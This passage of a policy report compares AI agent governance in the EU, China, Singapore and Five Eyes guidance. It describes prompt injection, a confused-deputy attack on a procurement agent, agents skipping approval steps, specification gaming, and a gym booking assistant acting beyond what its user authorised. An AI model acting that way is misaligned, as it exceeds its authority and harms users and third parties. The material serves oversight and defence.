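| For any office task, with a ban in the terms but hiring in the adverts | High-risk | The vendor |

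An assistant's class depends first on the vendor's whole presentation of it, of which the terms of service are only one part, though a deployer can alter the class by changing the assistant's purpose. A vendor that wants to stay out of the high-risk class would do better to make the assistant refuse to rank applicants than to rely on a contract clause. The refusal would make the high-risk use less feasible, which matters under the draft, and would also protect applicants, whereas a clause would only settle who is to blame if the assistant is used that way.

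All of this matters only for the uses listed in Annex III. If the manager had told the assistant to delete the firm's unpaid invoices, the firm might have gone out of business and its drivers might have lost their jobs, but managing invoices is not one of those uses.

### A draft without binding force

The Act required the European Commission to publish its classification guidelines by February 2026. The draft came out on 19 May, and the Commission's help page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gave 23 July as the end of the consultation. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The Commission had not published them by early December.

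Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They will still matter a great deal, because national authorities will probably use them as a starting point. Vendors are most likely to oppose the parts on agents and on broadly marketed systems, so a firm buying an office assistant today shouldn't treat those parts as settled.

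### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. Shortly before the first date, the EU changed both. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets these dates instead:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III, a delay of 16 months.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products under Annex I, a delay of 12 months.

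The official reason is that many countries were late in setting up their authorities, and the technical standards were late too. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

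The Commission wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, which give companies and workers more certainty but will apply even if the standards aren't ready by then. The dates could therefore well be postponed again.

The Omnibus also takes machinery out of the Act's direct regime. AI that controls an industrial press or a warehouse robot will answer mainly to the EU's Machinery Regulation, so that manufacturers don't have to follow two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission must write requirements equivalent to the Act's into that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. On paper the protection stays the same. In practice, workers beside those machines depend on rules that the Commission has yet to write. (The draft guidelines, which came out before the Omnibus became law, still list machinery among the products that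 the Act covers directly.)

Trade unions objected to the Omnibus as deregulation in the name of simplification. Employers already use AI to hire, supervise and dismiss people, and the delay makes workers wait another 16 months for safeguards the EU had promised them. Data protection and equality law still apply, and the Platform Work Directive separately protects people who work through apps, but none of these replaces the Act's duties on testing, logging and accuracy. The case for waiting is fairly strong for a small software company that can't afford to guess what the standards will require, but weaker for a large vendor, since the Act never made compliance depend on having a standard to follow.

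For some workers the wait may be much longer than 16 months. Under the amended Article 111, a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and new copies of the same system can still be sold after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged, but private employers have no such deadline, so a firm could keep using an unchanged ranking tool from 2027 for many years. Agents may lose the exemption sooner than older software because their vendors often replace the underlying model, which could well count as a significant change. The European Union left that question open in the Omnibus.

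## China's 2026 policy on AI agents

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese authorities issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Unlike the American memo and the EU AI Act, this policy was written specifically for AI agents. The three authorities were the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The policy's 38 short points cover research, standards, security and industrial promotion. It also names 19 typical settings for agents, from laboratories to courts, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

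Points 6 and 11 matter most for minimum safeguards. Point 6 sorts an agent's decisions by how much say the user has in them, while point 11 sorts agents by field of use. The wording of the Opinions is much weaker than press accounts suggest, though these accounts have some basis in the text. They often combine both points with a remark about standards in point 3 and present the result as settled duties. For example, City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reported that healthcare and public safety would face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls. The news site Forkast wrote that developers "must categorize" their agents' actions into three classes.

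### Three classes of decision

Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a newsletter article, includes a full English translation. In point 6 the authorities call for clear boundaries between three classes of decision:

- those that only the user may make,
- those that the agent may make if the user authorises it,
- those that the agent may make alone.

The user keeps the right to know about decisions an agent makes alone, and the final say over them. The agent must not go beyond what the user has authorised.

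The authorities don't assign any specific action to a class. They give no criterion for doing so, such as how much money is at stake or whether the action can be undone, and they don't say whether the developer, the deployer or a regulator should set the boundaries between classes. Geopolitechs lists practical questions this raises, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files or approve loans.

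It is also unclear what counts as authorisation. Approving every purchase could satisfy point 6 as written, but so could tapping "allow purchases" once and never being asked again, which gives the user very little protection. Similarly, having the final say over an agent's own decisions gives the user little control once the agent has done something irreversible. A sensible reading would let agents act alone only where the user can still reverse the result, but the authorities don't say this explicitly.

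### Two kinds of field

Point 11 concerns the whole product. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the sector's regulator are to decide which uses of agents are allowed. They can then require filing (the company registers its agent with the authorities), testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields, such as everyday entertainment and office work, the authorities rely on companies to assess themselves and report information, on the rules of platforms that distribute agents, and on industry self-regulation.

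The Opinions do not list sensitive sectors. The closest they come is point 3, where the authorities "support" writing mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security, but not finance or employment. These standards are still only planned, and they are separate from filing and recall. Geopolitechs expects financial and judicial agents to face strict treatment too, which is a plausible forecast.

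### A medical agent and a shopping agent

The clinic's assistant from the earlier sections and an agent that buys household goods show how the two classifications combine. The authorities give no examples, so the classes of decision below are only a reasonable guess at what a cautious company would choose.

| Agent and action | Class of decision (point 6) | Kind of field (point 11) |
|---|---|---|
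| Medical agent sends an appointment reminder | Agent alone | Probably sensitive |
| Medical agent books an examination | With authorisation | Probably sensitive |
| Medical agent changes a dose | Only the user | Probably sensitive |
| Shopping agent compares prices | Agent alone | Probably lower-risk |
| Shopping agent orders within a budget | With authorisation | Probably lower-risk |
| Shopping agent takes out a loan to pay | Only the user | Lower-risk, unless lending makes it finance |

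The medical agent may have to go through filing and testing even though some of its tasks are trivial. The shopping agent may reach the market based on its maker's own assessment, even though taking out a loan in the user's name could cost the user more than most medical bookings would. Merging the two classifications would wrongly imply that everything a medical agent does needs approval, or that nothing a shopping agent does needs it.

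Point 6 also has a gap that the table doesn't show. Point 6 protects the user, who may not be the person at risk. A doctor who uses the assistant has the right to know and the final say, but point 6 gives neither to the bus driver whose dose the assistant changes or to the passengers. It protects patients directly only when they use a medical agent themselves, for example to describe their symptoms before an appointment.

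### Healthcare, finance and employment

The authorities want more agents in all three fields, and what they write about each is mostly encouragement.

In **healthcare** (point 26), the authorities want better agents for analysing medical images, reasoning about diagnoses and drawing up individual treatment plans. They propose to "explore" agents that manage medicines, schedule surgery and keep records. Their wording is most cautious for agents that patients would use directly, such as those that question patients before a diagnosis or explain test reports, which should develop "gradually". The authorities speak of medical "assistance" agents, which suggests that a doctor stays in charge, but point 26 does not require a doctor to confirm a diagnosis or treatment plan.

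The **finance** point (21) covers agents for credit approval, transaction monitoring and account security. Their tasks would include predicting defaults, stopping credit card fraud and detecting money laundering, all of which protect the bank. If an agent freezes a shopkeeper's account by mistake, the shopkeeper may be unable to pay suppliers. Point 21 offers no explanation or appeal, and under point 6 the user is the bank, not the shopkeeper.

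For **employment** (point 27), the authorities suggest agents for promoting employment, training and assessing skills, and providing public services in labour relations. They also want agents for social insurance, labour arbitration and unpaid wages, and present these as a way to protect workers. An agent that helps a builder recover three months' pay would do that, but point 27 doesn't mention private employers that use agents to hire, supervise or dismiss people, which is where much of the danger to income lies. An office assistant that ranks job applicants, like the one at the haulage firm, could well be classed as office work and so fall into the lower-risk group.

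### What legal force the Opinions have

The Opinions contain no effective date and no fines. Xinhua, the state news agency, calls them "implementation guidelines" in its summary on the government's website. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of regulation, records their adoption on 8 May but no effective date. Some commentators describe the Opinions as enforceable since July 2026, but the official texts don't support this.

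*CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, accurately describes the document as "high-level opinions". The authorities propose to study security testing for agents, explore a system for evaluating it, and speed up research into policies and regulations. The credit ratings they propose for agent companies are voluntary. Even filing, testing and recall are to follow existing laws, regulations and standards, so a regulator needs authority from outside the document to order a recall.

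The July date probably comes from a different set of rules. Li (2026) explains in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that China's rules on humanlike AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July. They require providers to assess risks, offer a mode for minors, and hand users over to a person in an emergency. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to switch off customised characters in their chatbots shortly before the rules took effect. The headline called those characters "AI agents", which may have added to the confusion.

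China's statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information already apply to agents, and harm can lead to a lawsuit. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court announced guidance to judges on AI disputes, confirming that China had no dedicated AI law and that courts should use existing laws (*最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). Under the guidance, someone who sues over harm done with AI must normally show fault, unless a statute provides otherwise (People's Court Daily, *以人为本智能向善*, 2026). This is difficult for a patient who has no access to the agent's logs. The court's guidance on defective AI products may give some patients an easier route. The court also confirmed that a business can be liable if its algorithms set unreasonably different prices for different customers and cause them harm.

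### Sector rules and standards since May

Finance has moved furthest towards its own rules. Li reported in July that financial regulators were drafting guidelines on AI for banks and insurers. A bank's risk control committee would have to approve high-risk uses, and the bank would have to file its use of outside models with the CAC and could not train models on personal information. The guidelines cover AI in general, but they would require a specific body to approve a bank's high-risk agents before use, which the Opinions do not.

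Standards bodies have mostly worked on technical matters. In June, China issued its first national standard for connecting agents to one another, which gives each agent a digital identity (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). This identity resembles the identifier that OpenAI's paper proposed, but a pharmacy can't use it to determine whether the agent should be prescribing at all.

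On 1 July the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published a guideline on deploying and using agents securely. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes it as supporting people and organisations from the first assessment of an agent to its retirement. A month later, Hong Kong's privacy regulator based a checklist on it. The advice in PCPD (2026) includes establishing why the agent needs personal data, installing it only from official sources, and avoiding agents with clearly unreasonable security risks. This security advice is good practice for a clinic, but it does not cover which medical decisions the agent may make.

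A draft standard from July may eventually matter more. It sets out how to classify and grade the security risks of AI applications, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). If the final version has clear criteria, regulators could use it to fill in the tiers that point 11 leaves open. None of these documents is a mandatory standard for agents in healthcare or the other three sectors in point 3.

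Industry self-regulation, which the authorities want for the lower-risk fields, has come faster. In July the China Internet Association released a pact on how agents handle personal information, and Baidu was among the companies involved, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November a research institute under the industry ministry led twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, in launching a broader convention. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures, including stronger security, user protection and faster deployment of agents in manufacturing and commerce. The security and protection measures offer consumers some reassurance, but the companies that wrote the convention also profit from faster deployment.

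### Deploying and governing at the same time

The drafters start from the fact that agents are already widely used. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official says that assistants on phones and in the cloud are spreading quickly and make life easier, but warns that their autonomy and extensive permissions lead to leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control. On this view, waiting for a complete set of rules leaves people with unregulated agents in the meantime. The drafters add that practical use improves the technology. They want to proceed "from the easy to the difficult" (translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on China), so that early uses expose faults before agents take on harder work.

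Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It also reports that Chinese experts think people who fear agents running out of control are assuming that agents have unlimited resources and permissions. In practice, the experts argue, people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access and shut it down.

This is fairly convincing for a shopping agent. A spending cap limits the worst loss, most goods can be returned, and the maker would soon learn what to fix from a few thousand bad orders. But in medicine, an agent can suggest the wrong treatment without exceeding any quota or permission, and the patient may be harmed before anyone notices a pattern. A recall then protects only later patients. Starting with easy tasks would reduce this risk, but the authorities set no test that an agent must pass before moving on to harder ones, and they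 are already encouraging agents for diagnosis and treatment plans.

The plan's main weakness is that it sets a target and a deadline for adoption but not for the safeguards. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal that the Opinions are meant to serve, which is more than 70% adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. (City News Service overstates this by describing it as a target for agents alone.) There is no comparable deadline for the mandatory medical standards or for sorting decisions into the three classes. Officials who have to show progress by 2027 can count new agents much more easily than mistakes the safeguards prevented. Two of the three authorities are also responsible for promoting industry and growth.

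China can regulate more firmly when it chooses to. Its rules on humanlike AI had a fixed date and specific duties, and large companies withdrew features before that date. The authorities could also have set a fixed date for agents that diagnose patients or recommend treatment, and let shopping agents develop under lighter rules in the meantime.

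## Singapore's framework for agents and its risk tiers

China's authorities divided agents' decisions into three classes without giving criteria for sorting them. Singapore's government has published detailed criteria, but no organisation has to use them. They form part of the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which IMDA wrote for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents or buy them. The digital ministry, MDDI, announced the framework in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published version 1.5 in May and updated it in June. (The Singapore Consensus is a separate document about research priorities.)

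IMDA lists the properties that make an agent risky and the safeguards that reduce the risk. It leaves each organisation to define its own risk tiers.

### The risk factors

Five factors affect how severe a failure would be:

- **Field and use:** how much error the work tolerates, and how many important processes depend on the agent.
- **Sensitive data:** whether the agent can see personal or confidential information, and whether it keeps that information between sessions.
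- **Access to outside systems:** whether it could leak data to them or disrupt them.
- **Scope of action:** whether it can write as well as read, and how many different things its tools allow.
- **Reversibility:** how easily someone can undo its changes.

Another five affect how likely a failure is:

- **Autonomy:** whether the agent plans its own steps or follows a fixed procedure.
- **Task complexity:** how many steps the task has, and how much analysis each step needs.
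- **Exposure to outside systems:** whether it reads web pages or other content that may contain malicious instructions.
- **Outside suppliers:** whether a vendor provides or runs the agent, which leaves the deployer with less insight and control.
- **System complexity:** whether several agents interact and pass work to one another.

Most of these are properties of the agent and its actions, but one is the field in which the agent is used, so a clinic can rate a lost booking as more severe than a hairdresser would.

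Unlike the numerical scoring methods used in finance, the framework has no weights or cut-offs, so two clinics with the same assistant could both follow it carefully and disagree about whether the assistant may book appointments alone. IMDA also points out that some tasks don't need an agent. A clinic that only wants to send a reminder the day before each appointment can use ordinary software with fixed rules.

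### Four areas of safeguards

IMDA groups its advice into four areas:

- **Assess and limit the risks in advance.** The organisation applies least privilege, prescribes fixed procedures where it can, and prepares a way to take the agent offline. Each agent has its own identity, linked to a person or department. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, so a receptionist who can't open psychiatric notes can't let the assistant open them.
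- **Make people accountable.** The organisation divides duties among its managers, product teams, security staff and users, and settles the vendor's duties by contract. It also decides which actions need human approval.
- **Use technical controls.** Developers test the agent's whole sequence of steps as well as its final answer, release it gradually, monitor it, and review changes such as a new model. In a trial that Google ran with Singapore's government, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often added personal details the application didn't need. The testers had logged its reasoning, and found that it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it knew.
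- **Help users act responsibly.** Users should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, and whom to contact if it malfunctions or they dislike a decision. Staff who work with agents need training, partly so that they can still do the job when the agent fails.

The advice on users, like China's policy, offers much less to people who are affected by an agent but don't use it, such as the bus driver.

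### Actions that need approval

IMDA advises organisations to require a person's approval at significant points in the agent's work, and gives four kinds of example:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that could create legal liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
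- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions for which the user has asked to be consulted, such as purchases above a certain amount

This would be unworkable if followed literally, because a person would have to approve every message. That would include the interview reminders sent by an agent from Workday, a business software company that contributed a case study. The examples make more sense as a starting point, from which a company might exempt reminders but not dismissal letters.

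IMDA recommends that approval requests be short and clear and state the risk, rather than present pages of logs. For high-risk actions, it suggests that the reviewer write a justification before approving or rejecting. One way to avoid exhausting the reviewer is to ask less often, as Tencent's coding agent does. It can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval of a command can last permanently within a project, although a suspicious variant triggers a new request. This saves many clicks, but one click can authorise actions the user hasn't seen yet.

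### Why system limits are safer than prompts

If the clinic wants to stop its assistant from changing prescriptions, it could write "never change a prescription" in the prompt, the instructions the model reads before it starts. Or it could give the assistant an account that can't write to the prescription system. IMDA recommends the restricted account, especially for higher-risk actions.

Text planted in an email can override the model's prompt, but a restricted account still blocks unauthorized changes. The restriction also applies equally to all users, whereas prompts tend to vary from user to user. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to define with fixed rules, such as harmful content, which a second AI model may filter better.

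In May 2026 the agency applied this advice to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) explains that OpenClaw by default has the same file access as the person who installed it, and that it may obey anyone in a shared chat channel. By late April a public database listed more than 400 security vulnerabilities related to it.

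IMDA advises against using the open-source version in critical systems, for financial transactions or with sensitive personal data. Users should run several agents with narrow roles rather than one with access to everything, and keep them off devices that hold sensitive data. A permission gate should enforce approval, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask for it. The off switch, the logs and the limits on outgoing connections should run on a separate system that the agent can't alter.

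Users should also test whether approval works. IMDA's example is to ask OpenClaw to "clean up the folder" and check that it pauses, shows a preview and waits before deleting anything. Users should also test what happens if someone refuses approval. IMDA acknowledges that every restriction makes a personal assistant less useful, because it needs broad access to help.

### Checking the people who approve

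Reviewers can approve an agent's request at a permission gate without reading it, so IMDA tells organisations to audit their reviewers. The two main measures are the override rate, meaning how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, and response time. A payroll clerk who approves 200 changes in 20 minutes, for example, spends an average of six seconds on each. Organisations can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

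A low override rate may mean that nobody reads the requests, or that the agent is nearly always right, and IMDA doesn't say what rate should concern a company. Re-checking a sample of approved actions would help distinguish the two. IMDA also wants reviewers to know the subject and the agent's common mistakes, and wants the system to refuse an action by default when no reviewer is available.

### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

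The clearest example of tiers in the framework comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work. It replaced its own IT help desk system with an agent that reads every request from staff, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on three questions:

1. **Severity:** if the agent gets this wrong, how bad is it?
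2. **Reversibility:** can someone undo the action?
3. **Feasibility of oversight:** is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores put each type of request into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | Proposes a solution, adjusts it until the user confirms, and closes the ticket without an engineer |
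| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Investigates and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases of software into live use, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people do the work |

In the first tier, a reviewer also audits a sample of the agent's actions biweekly, using a record of its reasoning and confidence score. Dayos may later allow some automation in the third tier if better safeguards prove effective in real use.

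This division of labour is sensible because engineers spend no time on most of the routine requests, and the agent can't touch the systems where a mistake would do the most damage. But the tiers are less distinct than they look in the table. Access requests are in the first tier and changes to permissions are in the third, yet granting someone access often means changing a permission. A password reset is fully reversible only in the sense that Dayos can reset the password again. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor may have copied the files by then. Asking the user to confirm the reset doesn't prevent this, because the impostor would be the one confirming it.

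The agent also helps to decide which tier applies, because Dayos assigned each type of ticket to a tier in advance but the agent determines each ticket's type. If it misclassifies a security change as a simple access request, it may make the change without the engineer's approval. Blocking the agent's account from changing security settings would guard against this, in line with IMDA's preference for system limits.

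### An agent that changes staff pay

The same three questions suit decisions about livelihood. Suppose the haulage firm that hired a driver in an earlier example now has an agent that reads timesheets and edits payroll records. Its tasks might come out like this:

| Task | Severity of an error | Can the firm undo it? | Can a person check it? | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a payslip | Usually low | Yes, with a correction | Yes, by sampling | 1 |
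| Adds overtime from a timesheet | Moderate | Easily before payday, less so afterwards | Yes, quickly | 1 or 2 |
| Moves a driver to another pay grade | Moderate, and repeated every month | Partly | Yes, with the contract | 2 |
| Changes a driver's bank account | High: a thief may get the whole wage | Often not | Yes, by phoning the driver | 2 or 3 |
| Cuts pay to recover an overpayment | High for a driver with no savings | The money, but not the consequences | Yes, but it takes time | 3 |

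Rating the severity of an error takes judgement because it depends on the person affected. A shortfall of €150 may annoy one driver and leave another unable to pay the rent, and the firm seldom knows which drivers are in that position. It would be safer to rate the task by the driver whom the error would harm most.

Whether a payroll error can be fully reversed depends on when the firm catches it. Before payday, the firm can correct the figure in its database. Afterwards, it can still send the missing money, but it can't undo an eviction or a missed loan payment. Dayos's test doesn't cover this harm, because it asks only whether someone can undo the action.

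A more basic problem with the oversight question is that a "no" could support opposite conclusions. If nobody can realistically review 5,000 small changes a month, the firm might conclude that the agent shouldn't make them, or that it should make them without review. Working without review is fine for payslip explanations, but for pay cuts the lack of a feasible check should count against using the agent. Dayos's three questions alone don't establish that.

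The firm also has to decide whether to score each driver's rise separately or all of them together. A 2% annual rise looks harmless for one driver, but if the agent misreads the rule, it makes the same mistake for every driver on the same night.

Even overtime belongs in the second tier, because pay records are personal data and IMDA lists edits to sensitive data among the actions it suggests for approval. But companies in the framework set different limits on their agents. Workday doesn't let its HR agents initiate changes to workers' records. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the HR director issues a digital authorisation that specifies which records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks and logs anything outside those limits. This is a strong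 preventive control against theft, but a ceiling on the total won't show if one employee is underpaid.

### GovTech's baseline controls

Tiers determine how much an agent may do alone, but even an agent in the lowest tier needs some safeguards. For a fuller list, IMDA refers readers to a framework for choosing safeguards from GovTech, the agency that builds the Singapore government's digital services. This framework is also abbreviated ARC but is separate from the TrustX scheme. Its overview, GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, separates baseline risks, which all agents have, from risks that come with a particular capability.

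GovTech Singapore's *Baseline Controls* covers each part of an agent system:

- **Model:** use no models from unknown sources, and require human approval for high-impact or irreversible actions.
- **Tools:** use only tools that properly check identity, and test outside tools in isolation first.
- **Instructions:** have the agent summarise its task and ask for clarification before it proceeds.
- **Memory:** encrypt what the agent stores, and check the stored facts for errors.
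- **Links between agents:** check results between stages, and install circuit-breakers that stop an error from spreading.
- **Access:** apply least privilege, with credentials that expire.
- **Monitoring:** send alerts in real time, and keep logs from which someone can reconstruct each decision.

Other controls apply only to agents with a certain capability, meaning a kind of action the system can carry out by itself. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes these controls in more detail. An agent that searches the web needs filters against instructions hidden in web pages. An agent that makes business transactions should only propose them, with the user confirming each one and separate software executing it. An agent that manages data should have write access only if it strictly needs it, and the organisation should keep old versions of the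 data so it can restore them. The haulage firm's agent would therefore need the data controls as well as the baseline controls, whereas an agent that only explained payslips could do without most of the data controls.

Khoo and colleagues also grade the controls by how strictly an organisation must apply them. Level 0 controls are mandatory, an organisation may adapt level 1 controls, and level 2 controls are recommendations for high-risk systems. Logging everything that goes into and out of the model is level 0. Human approval for high-impact actions is generally level 1, but it becomes level 0 for agents that choose their own tools.

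GovTech's baseline lets each organisation decide which risks it has to address. The organisation rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and must address only those that reach thresholds it sets itself. In one worked example, an agent that compiles research has 38 possible risks. The company sets its thresholds at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks and 17 controls. It drops the risk of using an untrustworthy model because it already uses models from trusted providers and so rates the likelihood at 1. This is circular, since the company treats a safeguard it already has as a reason not to require that safeguard. A later team could switch to a cheaper, unverified model without breaking any control on the company's list. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their framework empirically.

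### A voluntary framework and its evidence

Companies wrote or supplied most of the roughly fifteen case studies in IMDA's framework. IMDA asks for examples of responsible deployment, so a company whose agent underpaid its staff has little reason to come forward. Dayos, which sells the platform its agent runs on, reports that it retired its old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it does not report how often the agent makes mistakes. None of the case studies includes an error rate for an agent in live use, so they are weak evidence that the tiers prevent harm, though they are good evidence that companies can put such tiers into practice.

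Deployers also assess their own risk, and IMDA leaves each one to decide whether the risk that remains after all safeguards is tolerable. At the haulage firm, the employer therefore decides how much risk to its drivers' pay is acceptable, and the drivers have no say. American agencies classify their own systems too, but they must report waivers and stop uses that don't comply.

Outside testing could help. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that in October 2026 IMDA launched a kit for testing agents and named the first five accredited testing companies. The kit covers whether an agent respected its permissions and whether its safeguards worked. Four of the five companies are also among the contributors IMDA thanks in the framework. Such overlap is to be expected in a small field, but it means that much of the expertise comes from companies that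 earn money from testing or deploying agents.

The voluntary approach has advantages. IMDA revised its advice within four months of launch, while the EU has had to postpone its binding rules because the standards weren't ready. Companies may also share more with an agency that isn't trying to fine them. Singapore's companies are still bound by broad statutes, including the Personal Data Protection Act and the Workplace Fairness Act, which MDDI (2025) told parliament already cover many AI risks.

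Members of parliament have pressed for binding requirements. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, and MDDI (2026) described the framework as guidance in its reply. In July Alex Yeo asked MDDI whether it would require human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as employment decisions. The pressure grew after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian healthcare database. In October the government said that existing rules apply to agents and that it was reviewing how to strengthen them, as Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. In November the government was still developing safeguards and standards with industry and other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

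Regulation is moving faster in finance. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that Singapore's central bank has issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, effective October 2027. They set out what supervisors expect, so a bank that ignores them will have to explain why to its regulator. A haulage firm in Singapore has no such supervisor for its payroll agent, so it can decide for itself whether to ask Dayos's three questions.

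## The Five Eyes advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks

Singapore's framework lets a haulage firm decide whether an agent may edit pay records. On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, gave stricter advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, their joint guidance, says organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This would rule out the pay-records agent if the firm took it literally.

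The advice is not binding. The agencies wrote it for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and businesses, and they focus mainly on security risks, such as leaked data, disrupted services and attackers taking control of an agent. They give much less attention to whether an agent makes good medical or hiring decisions.

The agencies don't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive", although they describe suitable tasks as repetitive and well-defined. On an ordinary reading, these terms exclude the clinic's assistant, even if it only books appointments, because health records are sensitive. They also exclude the American agent that suspends disability payments. An agent that reorders printer paper is probably fine, but the agencies would first ask whether the organisation could simplify the task or drop it, which may be safer than automating it.

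The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) included the limit to low-risk tasks in its short notice about the guidance, but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) left it out of its announcement and stressed that agents should not have broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Someone who read only the US announcement could reasonably conclude that narrow access to sensitive data is acceptable.

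### How a procurement agent approves the wrong payments

The agencies give five reasons for caution, starting with excess privileges, because an agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do. They illustrate this with an invented organisation that has an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save its staff trouble, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at launch. Then things go wrong in stages:

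1. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust whatever it does.
2. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the procurement agent uses, which nobody had considered a serious risk.
3. Through this tool, the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests, which it carries out with its own permissions.
4. The attacker can now change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do.
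5. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, so no alarm goes off and the organisation is slow to notice.

Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little access gets a trusted program with more access to act for them. An agent that judged genuine invoices perfectly could still fall for it. If the agent could only prepare payments for a clerk to release, the attacker would have to fool the clerk as well. If it could pay only known suppliers, up to a fixed amount, the attacker would gain much less.

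The agencies describe the organisation's losses, but other people could be harmed too. If the attacker redirects a payment meant for a self-employed driver, the driver may be unable to pay for fuel or rent while the organisation investigates.

### The other four reasons

**Poor configuration** means the organisation has set the system up badly. In the agencies' example, an agent sorts customer support requests and looks up account details. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company and gives it broad access without a proper review. The system checks permissions once at the start and reuses the result, so after an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps acting on an outdated approval. The attacker also reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds, because they are poorly separated from this one.

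**Unexpected behaviour** can occur without an attacker. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require restarts. This would meet the literal goal but defeat its purpose, a failure researchers call specification gaming.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a similar case at an Australian gym, first reported by ABC News in August, in which an AI assistant booked classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it. Booking a gym class is a low-risk task, and the other customer lost only a place in the queue. But the same behaviour on a hospital's waiting list could delay someone's treatment. An organisation therefore has to judge an agent's risk by what its access allows it to do to other people, as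 well as by its task.

**Linked failures** arise when several agents pass work to one another. The agencies describe a group of agents that plan, search for information and act. A small flaw makes them keep revising their plans until the system runs short of computing resources. Some then produce false results, which others accept as true. One selects a malicious tool that gives an attacker access to sensitive data. The original flaw might have looked harmless to anyone who tested each agent separately.

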